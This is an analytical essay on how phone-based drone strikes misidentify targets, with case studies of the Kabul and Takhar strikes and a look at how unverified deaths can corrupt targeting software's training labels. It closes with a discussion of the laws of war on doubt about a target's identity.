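The team had intelligence that the Afghan branch of Islamic State would use a white Corolla in its next attack. Corollas are the most common cars in Afghanistan, according to Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike*. When Ahmadi's car stopped at a compound the team had linked to the group, drones began following it. AFP's *US strike that killed 10 Afghan civilians did not violate law* (2021) reports that Said later concluded the team had followed the wrong Corolla. The account of the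 analysts' interpretations comes partly from military documents described in Khan's *Military Investigation Reveals How the U.S. Botched a Drone Strike in Kabul* (2023).

| What the team saw | What it inferred | What was happening |
|---|---|---|
| People exchanging a computer bag | Explosives, because the airport bomber was thought to have used such a bag | Ahmadi was collecting his employer's laptop |
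| Men loading containers into the car | Explosives | Ahmadi was taking water home |
| An "erratic route" with many stops | An attempt to avoid security cameras | Ahmadi was driving colleagues to and from work |
| A man approaching the car in a courtyard | A fellow plotter | Ahmadi's cousin was at the house |

A bomber might well do all of these things, but so might an aid worker with a car. Suppose an approver starts with a 20% chance that the driver is a bomber and treats each of five observations as three times more likely if he is. Together, the observations count as 3⁵, or 243, times more likely, and the probability rises to 98%. If each is really only 1.1 times more likely, together they are 1.6 times more likely, and the probability rises to 29%. The approver has five pieces of supporting evidence in both cases.

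General Kenneth McKenzie, who commanded US forces in the region, said the Kabul drone strike was "not a rushed strike", because the team had watched the car for eight hours and compared what it saw with other intelligence. In the same briefing, published by U.S. Central Command (2021), he said the team had not had time to study the driver's normal pattern of life. Analysts usually spend days or longer on this, according to Roll Call's *Pentagon investigator finds no crime in Kabul drone strike* (2021).

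More time might have helped, but only if it had produced a different kind of evidence. The team watched the car stop twice at a compound containing the office of Ahmadi's employer, the aid group Nutrition and Education International, and didn't know what the place was. A list of aid offices might have helped more than another day of video, because a driver who spends hours at an aid group's office is much more likely to be an aid worker than a bomber.

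Said considered the team's conclusion "not unreasonable" given its information, while Just Security found it hard to understand how anyone could treat such ordinary things as definite confirmation. Said is right that each inference was natural for people who already believed they were following a bomber three days after an attack. But Just Security has the better argument about the system, because the military had carried out such strikes for two decades and could have added a check on how often innocent drivers do the same things.

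Said did not think the underlying intelligence was necessarily wrong. In Janes' *USAF inspector general recommends airstrike procedure changes*, he says the likely failure was in linking it to a specific house and car. An agency that attributes a phone to the wrong man makes a similar error, because an accurate report about a threat can still lead to a strike on somebody who has nothing to do with it. Khan reports that a white Toyota was in fact used to launch rockets at the airport the next day, about 200 metres from the suspect compound. The New York Times identified the building Ahmadi had visited as his boss's home.

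General Christopher Donahue, who approved the strike, was the ground commander at the airport, while the strike team was in Qatar. CIA analysts were also watching through a drone and saw children shortly before the missile hit, but according to Just Security their warning did not reach the operators in time. An approver can therefore lack evidence that others on the same side already have.

Said recommended that strike teams include people whose job is to challenge the conclusion. Baldor's *Watchdog finds no misconduct in mistaken Afghan airstrike* quotes him saying such a person could have pointed out that the activity "could also be very benign". This would have helped in Kabul, where innocent explanations were easy to think of once someone looked for them. In a phone case, the challenger could point out that Musa might have the phone, but would need new evidence to find out whether he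 did.

### Checks that can tell two people apart

A check helps only if the named man is much more likely to pass it than the other people who might have the phone. The most direct check is recent proof of who is using the phone, such as the Israeli officer's call to Ahmad Turmus, who answered to his own name while he was under observation. An approver can at least ask when somebody last saw or heard the named man using the phone.

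That proof becomes less reliable with age. If a phone has a 1% chance each day of passing permanently to somebody else, the chance that it has stayed with the same person for *n* days is 0.99ⁿ. That is 93% after a week, 74% after 30 days and 55% after 60 days, the length of one of Obama's authorisations. These figures exclude short loans, which can make even proof from the same morning out of date.

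A second check is to compare the user's voice with a recording of the named man. The recording has to come from a source other than the phone, such as an old interview or a broadcast. Otherwise, if Musa has always been the user, analysts will compare two recordings of Musa and find a match, even though neither is of the named man.

The value of a match also depends on who else might be speaking. In the illustrative figures below, strangers pass the comparison 1% of the time and close relatives 30% of the time, because brothers can sound alike. If half the other possible holders are close relatives and half are strangers, the average pass rate is about 15.5%.

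| Check | Named man passes | Other holders pass | Likelihood ratio | 85% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The phone is at his house | 95% | 95% | 1 | 85% |
| The voice is male | 100% | 70% | 1.4 | 89% |
| The voice matches, and half the others are relatives | 95% | 15.5% | 6.1 | 97% |
| The voice matches, and the others are all strangers | 95% | 1% | 95 | 99.8% |

An agency that tested its voice comparison only on strangers would expect the risk in the last row and underestimate the true risk by a factor of about 15. Even when the possible speakers include relatives, voice comparison reduces the risk far more than confirming the speaker's sex does.

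The third check is a source that doesn't depend on the phone, such as a witness who knows the man by sight and has just seen him at the house. Ideally, the witness would say where the man was without first hearing where the phone was. Such a source can also help with the other claims. For example, a neighbour may know that Musa is a plumber or that Idris moved out in March.

This check is hardest to make where the risk of misattribution is greatest. JSOC had almost nobody on the ground in Yemen, and in Kabul the remaining US troops were confined to the airport. A witness can also lie or confuse two brothers, so an approver needs to know both what the witness said and how he recognised the man.

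The officers who spoke to +972 Magazine and the operator who spoke to The Intercept gave no error rates for voice comparison, informants or proof of who had a phone. Laboratory error rates based on clear recordings of unrelated people would be a poor substitute, because an analyst in a war may have only a few seconds of poor audio and several relatives who could be the speaker. The armed forces could estimate the rates by testing these checks on phones whose users they already knew, including phones that relatives had borrowed.

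### The cost in time

An intelligence source who defended the use of Lavender told +972 Magazine that in war "there is no time to incriminate every target", meaning to build a case against each one. Longer reviews would indeed take much more time. Twenty seconds on each of the 37,000 people Lavender marked would take 100 officers about two hours each, while an hour on each person would take them about a month of 12-hour days.

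Delay can also let a fighter escape. Suppose an army has 100 nominations, and in 85 of them the named man has the phone. If it strikes immediately, it hits 85 fighters and 15 other people. Suppose instead that it first makes a check with a ratio of 50. The named man passes this check 95% of the time, but one target in five gets away during the delay. The army then hits about 65 fighters and, most of the time, nobody else. It gives up about 20 strikes on fighters to avoid about 15 on the wrong people and whoever was near them.

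Whether that is a good exchange depends on what the fighters would do with the extra time. If one of them is driving a car bomb towards a crowded gate, an hour's delay could kill many people. The team in Kabul believed it faced such an attack, with the car about three kilometres from the airport. But Khan reports that one person interviewed for the military's investigation said new intelligence just before the strike indicated that the attack would not come until the next day. The team went ahead partly because it feared losing track of the car.

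The argument from urgency is much weaker when the target is a junior fighter asleep at home. The Israeli army used software to track men until they returned to their houses, for days if necessary, and it could usually have found the same man there on another night. It could therefore usually have spent another hour finding out who had brought the phone home.

In Yemen, the former operator said, going from gathering intelligence to carrying out a strike could take 18 months or longer. Analysts had plenty of time to establish who a man was and what he did, but they could establish who had his phone only in the last few minutes before the strike. The operator thought commanders who had waited so long for permission were more likely to take the first opportunity, even with a high chance of killing civilians, because they might never get another.

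## Why wrong attributions stay uncounted after a strike

When a missile kills the person carrying a tracked phone, the phone usually goes silent. The silence is evidence that the missile hit the phone, but it is about equally likely whether the target or his brother was carrying it, so it does little to show which man died. An agency that treats the silence as confirmation of the target's death will record a success even if the missile killed his brother.

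Examining a body could establish who was killed, but the attacker may have nobody there to do it. After a raid killed four people in the Afghan province of Takhar, the NATO-led force, ISAF, said that one was a major facilitator for an armed group and that the women among the dead were insurgents. The Afghanistan Analysts Network, a research group in Kabul, wrote that nobody could yet prove who the dead were.

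A target who survives could also expose the mistake, but he is safer if his enemies think he is dead. Even so, Yemen Peace Project's *New study says US kills as many as 28 people* describes militants in Yemen who turned up alive weeks or months after US or Yemeni officials announced their deaths.

In other cases the dispute lasts for years. The press reported that a US air strike in 2001 had killed Qari Ahmadullah, the Taliban's intelligence chief. Henry Crumpton, a former deputy head of counterterrorism at the CIA, described the supposed operation in a 2012 book, and a cousin of Ahmadullah's held at Guantánamo Bay also thought he was dead. A reporter concluded in *Did a Top Taliban Leader Fake His Own Death?* (Harper's Magazine, 2013) that he was still alive.

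### How analysts turned Zabet Amanullah into Muhammad Amin

The best-documented wrong attribution led to the air strike of 2 September 2010 in Takhar, which killed Zabet Amanullah and nine other people in an election convoy. For *The Takhar attack*, Clark (2011) interviewed survivors, witnesses, police and Afghan officials. She also interviewed senior officers in the US Special Forces unit that carried out the strike, so her account includes their reasoning.

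The operation began with information from a detainee in US custody. According to Clark's report, as quoted in emptywheel's *Killing Democracy with Bad Intelligence* (2011), it led the unit to his relative Muhammad Amin, the Taliban's shadow deputy governor of Takhar. By monitoring phones, analysts mapped a network linked to the Taliban and the Islamic Movement of Uzbekistan (IMU), another armed group. One of the numbers Amin called was in Kabul.

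That number belonged to Amanullah. He had fought against the Soviet occupation and later for the Taliban, but had laid down his arms in 2001. Daily Kos' *A Targeted Killing*, which summarises Clark's biography of him, says he then researched war crimes for a human rights project. He still knew some Taliban fighters, as a former commander from the same province might. In 2010 he was living openly in Kabul, and that summer he returned to Takhar to work on his nephew's parliamentary campaign.

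The analysts then wrongly came to believe that the SIM in the Kabul phone had passed to Amin and that he was now using the name Zabet Amanullah as an alias. After that, they tracked Amanullah under Amin's name.

In CorpWatch's shorter account, the detainee gave interrogators a phone number as Amin's, so the mistake would have started with his tip. Clark's version is more likely to be right because she got it from the unit. If so, the detainee's tip was good and the only mistake was an inference about who had a SIM. Of the five claims behind a phone-based strike, only the identity claim was false, since one man used the phone, he had it with him that day, the aircraft found it, and Amin was a Taliban official.

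The supposed alias made the mistake very hard to notice. Whenever the phone's user said he was Zabet Amanullah, the analysts could take this as Amin using his alias, but the real Amanullah would say the same thing. Asking the user's name, which confirmed Ahmad Turmus's identity, would not have helped here unless somebody also checked whether a real Zabet Amanullah existed.

Nobody checked who Amanullah was. According to The Independent's *Intelligence failures 'led to deaths of Afghan civilians'*, Clark thought watching election coverage on national television or talking to local people would have been enough to find out. The officers told her they had not heard of Qazi Kabir, a former governor of Takhar and one of its most powerful men. When she asked about the real Amanullah, they replied that they were targeting the telephones, not tracking a name.

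The strike hit a convoy of six vehicles. *Know Your Enemy* (Marchant, 2019), a legal study of targeting mistakes, compares the accounts. Jets dropped two bombs, and helicopters arrived soon after. ISAF told Clark that something was seen "fluttering" in the car, so the pilots got permission to fire at its occupants again. A witness said a helicopter shot Amanullah and nobody else. Both accounts suggest the aircrew hit the man they had been sent to kill.

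### What officials said after the strike

In its first statement, quoted in *Reconstructie aanval in Takhar met burgerdoden van 2 September 2010* (2011), ISAF said it had been unable to send a ground force immediately to assess the results, but reported 8 to 12 insurgents killed or injured. Officials then repeated and extended the claim.

| Date | Official statement | Basis given |
|---|---|---|
| 2 September 2010 | The strike killed or injured 8 to 12 insurgents | Tracking of the car; weapons seen on passengers |
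| 3 September | US Defense Secretary Robert Gates confirms that a senior IMU official died | None |
| 4 September | ISAF has captured the man who replaced Amin | None |
| 5 September | ISAF has killed the man who replaced Amin | None |
| 12 September | ISAF is "very confident" that the target died | Intelligence and video of the strike |
| May 2011 | Later intelligence confirmed Amin's death | Secret |

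The two replacements are different people. ISAF Joint Command's *Senior Taliban military commissioner captured in Takhar* (2010) identifies the replacement as an unnamed prisoner. A release carried a day later by DVIDS (2010), the US military's media service, identifies the replacement as a commander called Attallah, who died in the same operation. The second release may have been a correction. Either way, a report that someone has taken over a man's job can look like evidence that the man is dead, even if its author only assumed that the job was vacant.

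The assessment of 12 September, by a team from ISAF and two Afghan ministries, was a real attempt to check the result. According to ISAF Joint Command's *Assessment of civilian casualties in Takhar complete* (2010), the team could not rule out civilian deaths, and the video showed no campaign material on the outside of the car. The lack of campaign material was relevant to whether the crew could have recognised an election convoy, but it could not show who was inside. The team's leader, Brigadier General Luigi Scollo, asked why an election official or candidate had been travelling with a known terrorist, though an obvious explanation was that the man was not a terrorist.

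Others repeated the claim as fact. Long War Journal (2010) reported that the United States had killed Amin and several of his bodyguards.

### The living Amin and the military's case

Clark's strongest evidence is that Amin was still alive. Michael Semple, a Taliban specialist at Harvard who had worked with Amanullah on human rights research, spent six months looking for Amin and met him in Pakistan in March 2011. Amin carried an identity card in that name, said that he had been deputy governor of Takhar and described family relationships that the Special Forces had recorded. In a reply to ISAF quoted in *Pretty Unreal* (Foust, 2011), the Afghanistan Analysts Network said that Clark had checked the biography the unit gave her against Amin's own account and two independent sources.

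Amin told Semple that he had spoken to Amanullah by phone about two days before the strike. Afterwards, Amin saw his own name in the news, realised the attack had been meant for him, and discussed it with nobody. Without Semple's search, the military's record might never have been seriously challenged.

In NPR's *Afghan Raids Common, But What If Target Is Wrong?* (2011), Lieutenant Colonel John Dorrian, a NATO spokesman, said that coalition forces had tracked the man for nearly six months, that several sources of intelligence confirmed his identity, and that intelligence gathered after the strike confirmed Amin's death. In a New York Times report, *Murky Identities and Ties Hinder NATO's Hunt for Afghan Insurgents, Report Says* (2011), he added that a family member had provided confirmation. General David Petraeus, who commanded the force, later cited days of continuous surveillance and said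 "we knew". The military said that it couldn't publish its proof without exposing intelligence methods.

An agency can have good reasons for such secrecy, and its files may contain evidence that would change an outsider's mind. But the evidence it has described doesn't distinguish between the two men. Analysts tracked the same phone for six months and watched whoever had it. The New York Times report doesn't explain whose relative gave the confirmation or what he confirmed. If one of Amanullah's relatives confirmed that Zabet Amanullah was dead, that was true, but it doesn't distinguish between the two men either.

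The military's best remaining argument is that Semple met an impostor. The Taliban would have had a motive to send one, but the impostor would have needed to know the family details in the unit's notes and to satisfy two other sources. It is far more likely that Amin and Amanullah were two different men and that the strike killed the wrong one.

The military could use its own records to test whether Amin was still alive after the strike. If Amin called Amanullah on the tracked phone two days before the strike, the records should show the call and the number he called from. If calls on that phone after 2 September had the same voice, Amin was alive.

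The World (2016) contrasted the Takhar strike that killed Amanullah with a mistaken strike in Nangarhar, which the military had publicly acknowledged. Six years after Amanullah's death, the military had not done so in his case.

### The dead recorded as enemies

Afghans have long complained that foreign forces kill people and then decide whether they were militants. A man who lost his father in an air strike told Human Rights Watch (2018), "When they kill civilians they say [they] killed Daesh", meaning Islamic State. This is one man's opinion, but leaked US documents describe a system that could mislabel civilians in this way.

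The documents come from the Drone Papers, which The Intercept published in October 2015. Statewatch's *The Drone Papers* lists them, including slides on Operation Haymaker, a US special operations campaign in north-eastern Afghanistan. According to The Intercept, Haymaker's air strikes killed more than 200 people between January 2012 and February 2013, but only 35 were the intended targets. During one five-month period, nearly nine in ten of those killed were not.

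The military recorded the others as "enemy killed in action". The anonymous source who leaked the documents said the military used this label for unidentified men of fighting age unless evidence emerged that they were not combatants. Since few people looked for such evidence, the label would usually stay.

Some of the 165 others Haymaker killed were probably fighters who happened to be with the target, so these figures don't show that it killed 165 civilians. They also don't show how often the military attributed a phone to the wrong person, because someone killed alongside the intended target is counted the same way as someone killed after being mistaken for him.

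The 35 successes could also include misattributions. The military called each one a "jackpot" based on its own judgment about who had died. By the same rules, it would have recorded Takhar as one jackpot and nine other enemies killed, even though misidentifying the target was the central mistake.

Israeli military intelligence kept a stricter record in Gaza, a database that listed militants by name. In August 2025 the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that, as of May, the database listed about 8,900 members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad as dead or probably dead. Gaza's health ministry had counted about 53,000 deaths by then.

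8,900 ÷ 53,000 ≈ 17%

The reporters concluded that about 83% of the dead were civilians. The Israeli military disputed their figures. The calculation could overstate the civilian share, because it counts as civilians all fighters whom Israel had not identified by name. It could understate the share if some of the 8,900 were not militants or were still alive. The database is useful because somebody had to attach a name to each death, which is harder than labeling an unidentified man an enemy.

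A name in the database doesn't prove that the army hit the right person. If the army tracked Nabil's phone and killed his brother Fadi, who was carrying it, an analyst might well list Nabil as probably dead. Fadi would appear only in the health ministry's total.

### Men reported killed more than once

Another way to find errors is to look for people reported killed more than once. Reprieve's *You Never Die Twice* (2014) searched public reports of US drone strikes for such cases and found that some men had been reported killed as many as seven times. According to Law in Action's *The CIA Drone War*, the search covered Yemen and Pakistan from November 2002 to November 2014. It identified 41 such men, and the strikes reportedly aimed at them killed as many as 1,147 other people.

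That is 28 unknown people for each named man. Because Reprieve selected men whom earlier strikes had apparently missed, this average can't be applied to the whole drone programme, though news reports often use it that way. A man who died in the first strike aimed at him would not be in the sample. The average also hides large differences between the men. Reprieve's *Exposing the real-life impact of drones* says that attempts to kill Ayman al-Zawahiri, who later became al-Qaeda's leader, killed 76 children and 29 adults, about 9% of the total.

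The same page says that the United States needs three attempts on average to kill an important target. The selection inflates this figure as well. If each attempt has an independent chance *p* of success, a man who survives the first one will on average face 1/*p* more, so

average attempts among men who survived the first = 1 + 1/*p*

An average of three in this group would mean that half of all attempts succeed, and not one in three.

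Reprieve relied on press reports and anonymous leaks, so its count could be wrong. Security sources may have given reporters the name of someone who was never the target. The Columbia Law School Human Rights Institute examined counts of drone deaths in Pakistan in 2011 and found that the underlying news stories often depended on anonymous Pakistani officials and used no standard definition of a militant. The 1,147 unknown people may therefore include fighters as well as civilians.

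Repeated reports of a man's death also don't show why the earlier strike failed to kill him. He may have lent his phone, left the house an hour before or survived with injuries. Reprieve's count is good evidence that officials announced deaths they had not verified, but it can't show how often strikes were misattributed. It also leaves out mistakes in which the target was reported dead only once. Amin's case would have been one of these if he had stayed hidden.

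### How recorded deaths could teach a classifier its own errors

An unverified death can cause further harm if an agency uses it as a training label, an example used to train software to identify militants. In Amanullah's case, this would train the software to treat a campaign worker's travel around Takhar and calls to prominent people as typical of a Taliban deputy governor. Everyone who had called him, including his nephew the candidate, would be a direct contact of a supposedly confirmed militant.

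In a hypothetical example, software scores people by how many others with the same pattern of phone use are on a list of known militants. The army then attacks people with either of the patterns below. It kills 5% of the fighters and 10% of the ambulance drivers, who are easier to find because they don't hide. It then adds all the dead to the list of known militants.

| | Fighters | Ambulance drivers |
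|---|---|---|
| People with this pattern | 20,000 | 500 |
| On the list at first | 990 (5%) | 10 (2%) |
| Killed and added to the list | 1,000 | 50 |
| On the list afterwards | 1,990 (10%) | 60 (12%) |

At first the ambulance drivers score less than half as high as the fighters. After one round they score higher, although nobody has learned anything new about them. If the army had recorded the 50 deaths as mistakes, the drivers' share would have stayed at 2%.

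The same records would also make any test of the software unreliable. Of the 1,050 people killed, 1,000 were fighters, so the true precision was about 95%. An analyst who checked the results against the army's list would find all 1,050 names there and report a precision of 100%.

Mistakes do much more damage when they fall on people with the same habits, which is likely if the software's own scores helped select those people. Fifty wrong names scattered at random across a population of two million would hardly change any one group's score.

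This risk is inferred from how such software learns. Neither the NSA's courier slides nor the officers' accounts of Lavender describe training on records of the dead, but the slides show a way it could happen. The NSA's analysts took extra training examples from intelligence reports that contained the word "courier", which would include a report that a strike had killed a courier. The source who worked with Lavender's training team described a different but related problem, that the team used the label "operative" loosely enough to include civil defence workers.

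An agency could avoid the problem by using only deaths confirmed by a body, a witness or a funeral. It would then have fewer examples, and they would over-represent militants whose deaths are easy to confirm.

### What the Somalia figures can and can't show

In November 2026 Airwars and The Intercept published a study of whether civilian harm changed after the US military began using artificial intelligence in Somalia. The Pentagon introduced the system, Project Maven, there in December 2017. Its software was trained on thousands of hours of drone footage to detect objects or possible targets in images and video (Shabibi 2026, *Maven's dawn*). In Somalia, Maven was used to analyze images, not to attribute phones, so the study has no direct evidence about misattributed phones. It is relevant because the same lack of records affected it.

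Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives the study's figures for the two years on either side of Maven's arrival.

| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, at least | 25 | 79 |
| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes that reportedly harmed civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

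Most of the increase came from the greater number of strikes. At the earlier rate, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, which accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The rise from one strike in seven to just over one in five could also be due to chance, given so few strikes.

Maven may have increased the number of strikes, since one of its purposes was to find more targets faster. But other things changed at about the same time. President Trump declared part of Somalia an area of active hostilities, which loosened a rule requiring near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. Lower-ranking commanders could now approve strikes, and the military used more private contractors.

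To separate these causes, a researcher would need to know which strikes used Maven and compare them with others under the same rules. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used it. In *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, Shabibi (2026) therefore claims only that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The data don't show that it increased harm either.

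The military itself may not know whether AI helped choose a target. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) investigated the death of Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student killed in Iraq in February 2024. A senior US official had said that Maven helped identify targets in that night's strikes, and the military later accepted that it had killed him by mistake. Its spokesperson first said there was no sign that AI had played any part in choosing the target, then said the military had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the strikes the official had described. Airwars has read hundreds of US assessments of civilian harm and found none that examined the technology used to choose the target.

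Even the number of civilians killed is disputed. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* estimates that US actions there have killed between 91 and 167 civilians since 2007, while the US military confirms five. Some of the difference may come from strikes by other countries. New America's *An Alleged Turkish Strike in Somalia Emphasizes the Challenge of Tracking Strikes* warns that broad criteria like those of Airwars can lead researchers to attribute such strikes to the United States.

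The same gap prevents anyone outside the military from measuring misattribution, which would require knowing which strikes relied on a phone, whom the military thought it was attacking and who died. *US Announces Two More Airstrikes in Somalia* (DeCamp, 2026) reports that US Africa Command acknowledged 106 strikes in Somalia between the start of 2026 and 3 December, but that it stopped sharing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm in 2025.

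## What the laws of war require when the phone's holder is in doubt

A strike that kills the wrong person can be legal under the laws of war, also called international humanitarian law. These laws let armed forces attack enemy fighters and forbid them to attack civilians, but whether an attacker broke them depends on what it knew at the time and what it did to find out more. Two rules in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, matter most when someone other than the target might have the phone.

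Article 50 requires an attacker who doubts whether a person is a civilian to treat that person as one. Article 57 requires anyone who plans or decides on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target isn't a civilian. "Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances. Under the Pentagon's Law of War Manual, according to Just Security, those circumstances include how much a precaution is likely to help civilians and the time, resources or money it would take.

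An attacker can comply with Article 50 and still violate Article 57, or the reverse. If a commander is 95% sure, Article 50 may not bar the attack, but Article 57 still requires a one-minute check if that could catch some of the remaining errors. A commander who has made every feasible check and is still only 50% sure has complied with Article 57 but must hold fire under Article 50.

### Which states accept these rules

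The treaty binds Britain and Germany but not the United States or Israel, which never ratified it. It also applies mainly to wars between states, whereas most phone-based strikes have targeted members of armed groups. In wars against such groups, attackers are subject to customary law, the rules that states have come to accept as binding through their practice. The American and Israeli governments accept that they must distinguish fighters from civilians and take feasible precautions, and the main disagreement is over what the law requires when an attacker is unsure who the target is.

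Even some states that ratified the treaty read Article 50 narrowly. Britain declared that the article applies only to substantial doubt that remains after an assessment, and that it doesn't override a commander's duty to protect his troops. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes and interprets these laws, accepts that many states object to a strict reading. Just Security quotes the ICRC's view that an attacker must carefully assess whether there are "sufficient indications to warrant an attack". The ICRC also acknowledges that states have hardly addressed doubt in wars against armed groups.

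The Pentagon denied in its 2015 manual that customary law contained any presumption of civilian status. One reason was that such a presumption might demand more certainty than war allows. Another, quoted in the Lieber Institute's *2023 DoD Manual Revision*, was that fighters might exploit it by hiding among civilians.

In July 2023 the Pentagon reversed its position and said commanders had a legal duty to presume that people were protected unless the available information indicated otherwise. It also added a section to its law of war manual on feasible steps to verify targets. Caroline Krass, then the Pentagon's general counsel, explained the changes in the Lieber Institute's *Department of Defense Issues Update to DoD Law of War Manual* (2023) and wrote that commanders could still make quick decisions in good faith.

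The presumption's practical effect depends on how much evidence is needed to overcome it, as Lawfare points out. A commander who is 60% sure and one who is 95% sure could both say that their information "indicates" a fighter. The presumption clearly prevents an attack when there is no evidence either way, as with the brothers Tariq and Walid, whose phone records fitted both of them equally well.

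### "Near certainty" and the changes since 2025

American presidents have sometimes set a higher standard as a matter of policy. Barack Obama's 2013 rules for strikes outside war zones required "near certainty" that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. Joe Biden restored this approach in October 2022 with the *Presidential Policy Memorandum Governing Direct Action Counterterrorism Operations*. Kokotakis (2023) reports that the memorandum required the president's permission for strikes on suspected militants outside Iraq and Syria. According to a Just Security podcast, both sets of rules favored strikes on identified, high-value targets over signature strikes, although Biden's also let the president approve exceptions.

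Neither president publicly defined "near certainty" as a percentage. If it means 95%, and an approver has to be right about who uses the phone, whether he is a militant and whether he has it now, confidence in each claim has to average about 98%, since 0.983³ ≈ 0.95. The standard may be less strict in practice than it sounds. According to an assessment of Biden's rules in Just Security, a strike in Somalia under this standard reportedly caused an unexpected casualty.

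Policy is also easy to change. Donald Trump rescinded Biden's memorandum on 30 January 2025 and restored the rules from his first term, according to the White House's *Report on the Legal and Policy Frameworks* (2026). The following month Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a directive that gave commanders more freedom to approve strikes. Officials told CBS News that the changes also widened the range of people commanders could target (*Trump eases rules on military raids and airstrikes*). These decisions removed limits that earlier presidents had chosen to add, but a president can't release American forces from the laws of war.

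### Who counts as a member of an armed group

Fighters in an armed group don't have the legal status of a state's soldiers, so an attacker has to show why a particular person has lost a civilian's protection. A civilian who takes a direct part in hostilities loses that protection for as long as he does so. Under guidance the ICRC published in 2009, a member of an armed group loses it for longer if he has a "continuous combat function", meaning his regular role is to prepare, carry out or command acts of direct participation.

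Marchant recounts that many of the experts the ICRC consulted disagreed so strongly with the guidance that they asked it to remove their names. The United States takes a broader view of membership, so it may consider someone a target whom the ICRC would call a civilian. But under both approaches, knowing a fighter is not enough to make someone a target.

Marchant argues that metadata alone can't prove membership, because it shows that people communicated but not what they said or did. She is right about contact networks, since a commander and a village liaison may call the same people, as the dispute over Ahmad Turmus's job showed. But her conclusion may be too broad for location records. A phone's presence at five remote rocket sites at the moment of each launch would be strong evidence of what its user did. The attacker would still need to know who that user was and whether he still had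 the phone.

### Heller's test for signature strikes

The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller offered the best-known legal test for signatures. In a lecture summarised by the UCLA International Institute (2013), he asked whether a signature, if true, would make someone a lawful target, and whether the attacker had enough evidence that the person matched it. A strike is lawful only if both answers are yes. The table gives his verdict on six signatures. The right-hand column, which isn't Heller's, adds what phone records could show.

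| Signature | Heller's verdict | What phone records could show |
|---|---|---|
| Transporting weapons | Adequate | The journey, but not the cargo |
| Being in a known al-Qaeda compound | Adequate, but a mainly civilian compound only while in military use | A phone in or near the compound |
| Being a man of military age in an area of terrorist activity | Inadequate | A phone in the area |
| Consorting with known militants | Inadequate | Calls and shared journeys |
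| Travelling with armed men in trucks in al-Qaeda territory | Inadequate | Phones moving together, but not weapons |
| Facilitating terrorism | Depends on the kind of help | Contact, but not the help given |

Phone records are best at showing contact with militants, which Heller considers inadequate grounds for a strike. They are much worse at showing what someone carried or what help he gave, and the legality of a strike can depend on those facts. For example, Heller thinks an attacker may target someone who guides an armed group or brings it ammunition during fighting, but not someone who recruits for it, finances it or feeds its members, even though all of them might call the same commander.

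Heller relied on reported signatures because the US government kept its list and evidence secret. He thought confirming membership would often require following someone over time through intercepted communications and human sources. Such sources were scarce in the parts of Pakistan and Yemen where the most controversial strikes took place. In Opinio Juris' *New Article on the Legality of Signature Strikes* (2012), he also concluded that most signature strikes allowed by the laws of war would violate human rights law, which governs killings outside an armed conflict.

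### Doubt about identity can become doubt about status

Article 50 concerns doubt about whether a person is a civilian, not doubt about his name. Suppose Nabil is certainly a fighter, but his brother Fadi, a civilian, might have Nabil's phone. Because the missile will hit whoever has the phone, an attacker who is unsure which brother has it is also unsure whether the person it would hit is a civilian.

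The probability that the person holding the phone is a fighter is

P(holder is a fighter) = P(named man has it) × P(he is a fighter) + P(someone else has it) × P(that person is a fighter)

Suppose the attacker is 85% sure that the named man has the phone and 90% sure that the named man is a fighter. If the other possible holders are relatives, 20% of whom are fighters, the probability that the person with the phone is a fighter is (0.85 × 0.90) + (0.15 × 0.20), or about 80%. If they are men who swapped SIMs at a Taliban meeting, 95% of whom are fighters, the probability is about 91%. The same doubt about identity matters much less legally in the second case.

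In *Eyes Wide Shut*, their reply to The Intercept's article on phone tracking, the former US military lawyers Jenks and Corn called the accidental killing of a Taliban leader other than the target "not a problem". The law professors Ryan Goodman and Derek Jinks disagreed in Just Security, pointing out that Obama's policy was often to target only senior members. The mistake can also affect proportionality, the rule that the expected harm to civilians must not be excessive compared with the military advantage. Killing a senior commander might justify a risk to several civilians that killing a junior fighter wouldn't.

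### Does finding the phone verify the person?

The Special Forces officers in the Takhar case said they were targeting telephones. A phone can arguably be a military objective if fighters use it to organise attacks, but Marchant thinks destroying one phone is unlikely to bring a definite military advantage. The real target is the person holding it, so Article 57 requires the attacker to verify something about that person.

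Human Rights Watch doesn't consider a phone a reliable stand-in for a person, and warns that an attacker that relies on phone location may be failing to take all feasible precautions. Goodman and Jinks are more flexible and consider a phone a useful proxy, though its value declines, perhaps very quickly, after the intelligence is collected. An attacker will usually need other evidence about the target when it strikes, and if it knows that militants pass phones to civilians, it has to take this into account.

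Jenks and Corn reply that armed forces have always relied on signals. A missile can follow an enemy radar's emissions, and a commander can fire back at the place a mortar bomb came from without seeing who launched it. These comparisons show that the law doesn't require an attacker to see its target. But the radar is a military object, and someone has just fired a weapon from the mortar's position. A phone's signal doesn't show that its holder is a fighter or is doing anything hostile.

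They also blame the militant who gives his phone to a civilian as a decoy. Goodman and Jinks agree that this could be a war crime, but point to Article 51(8), under which one side's violations don't release the other from its duties to civilians. The blame also depends on the militant's intention. A father who lends his son a phone without knowing it is tracked isn't using him as a shield.

Goodman and Jinks don't think phone tracking necessarily kills more civilians. They note that, by the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's count, the civilian casualty rate from strikes in Pakistan fell as the use of phone tracking grew. This is a fair challenge to The Intercept's argument, although the fall may have had other causes.

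### Is a good average enough?

One of the Israeli officers who described Lavender said that the army treated mistakes "statistically". The argument for doing so has five steps:

1. The law requires reasonable decisions, and some reasonable decisions turn out to be wrong.
2. Tests show that a system is right about, say, 90% of the people it marks.
3. Officers judging the same people unaided would be wrong more often, especially if they were tired or angry.
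4. An army should use the method that kills fewer people by mistake.
5. An officer may therefore approve each person the system marks without checking further.

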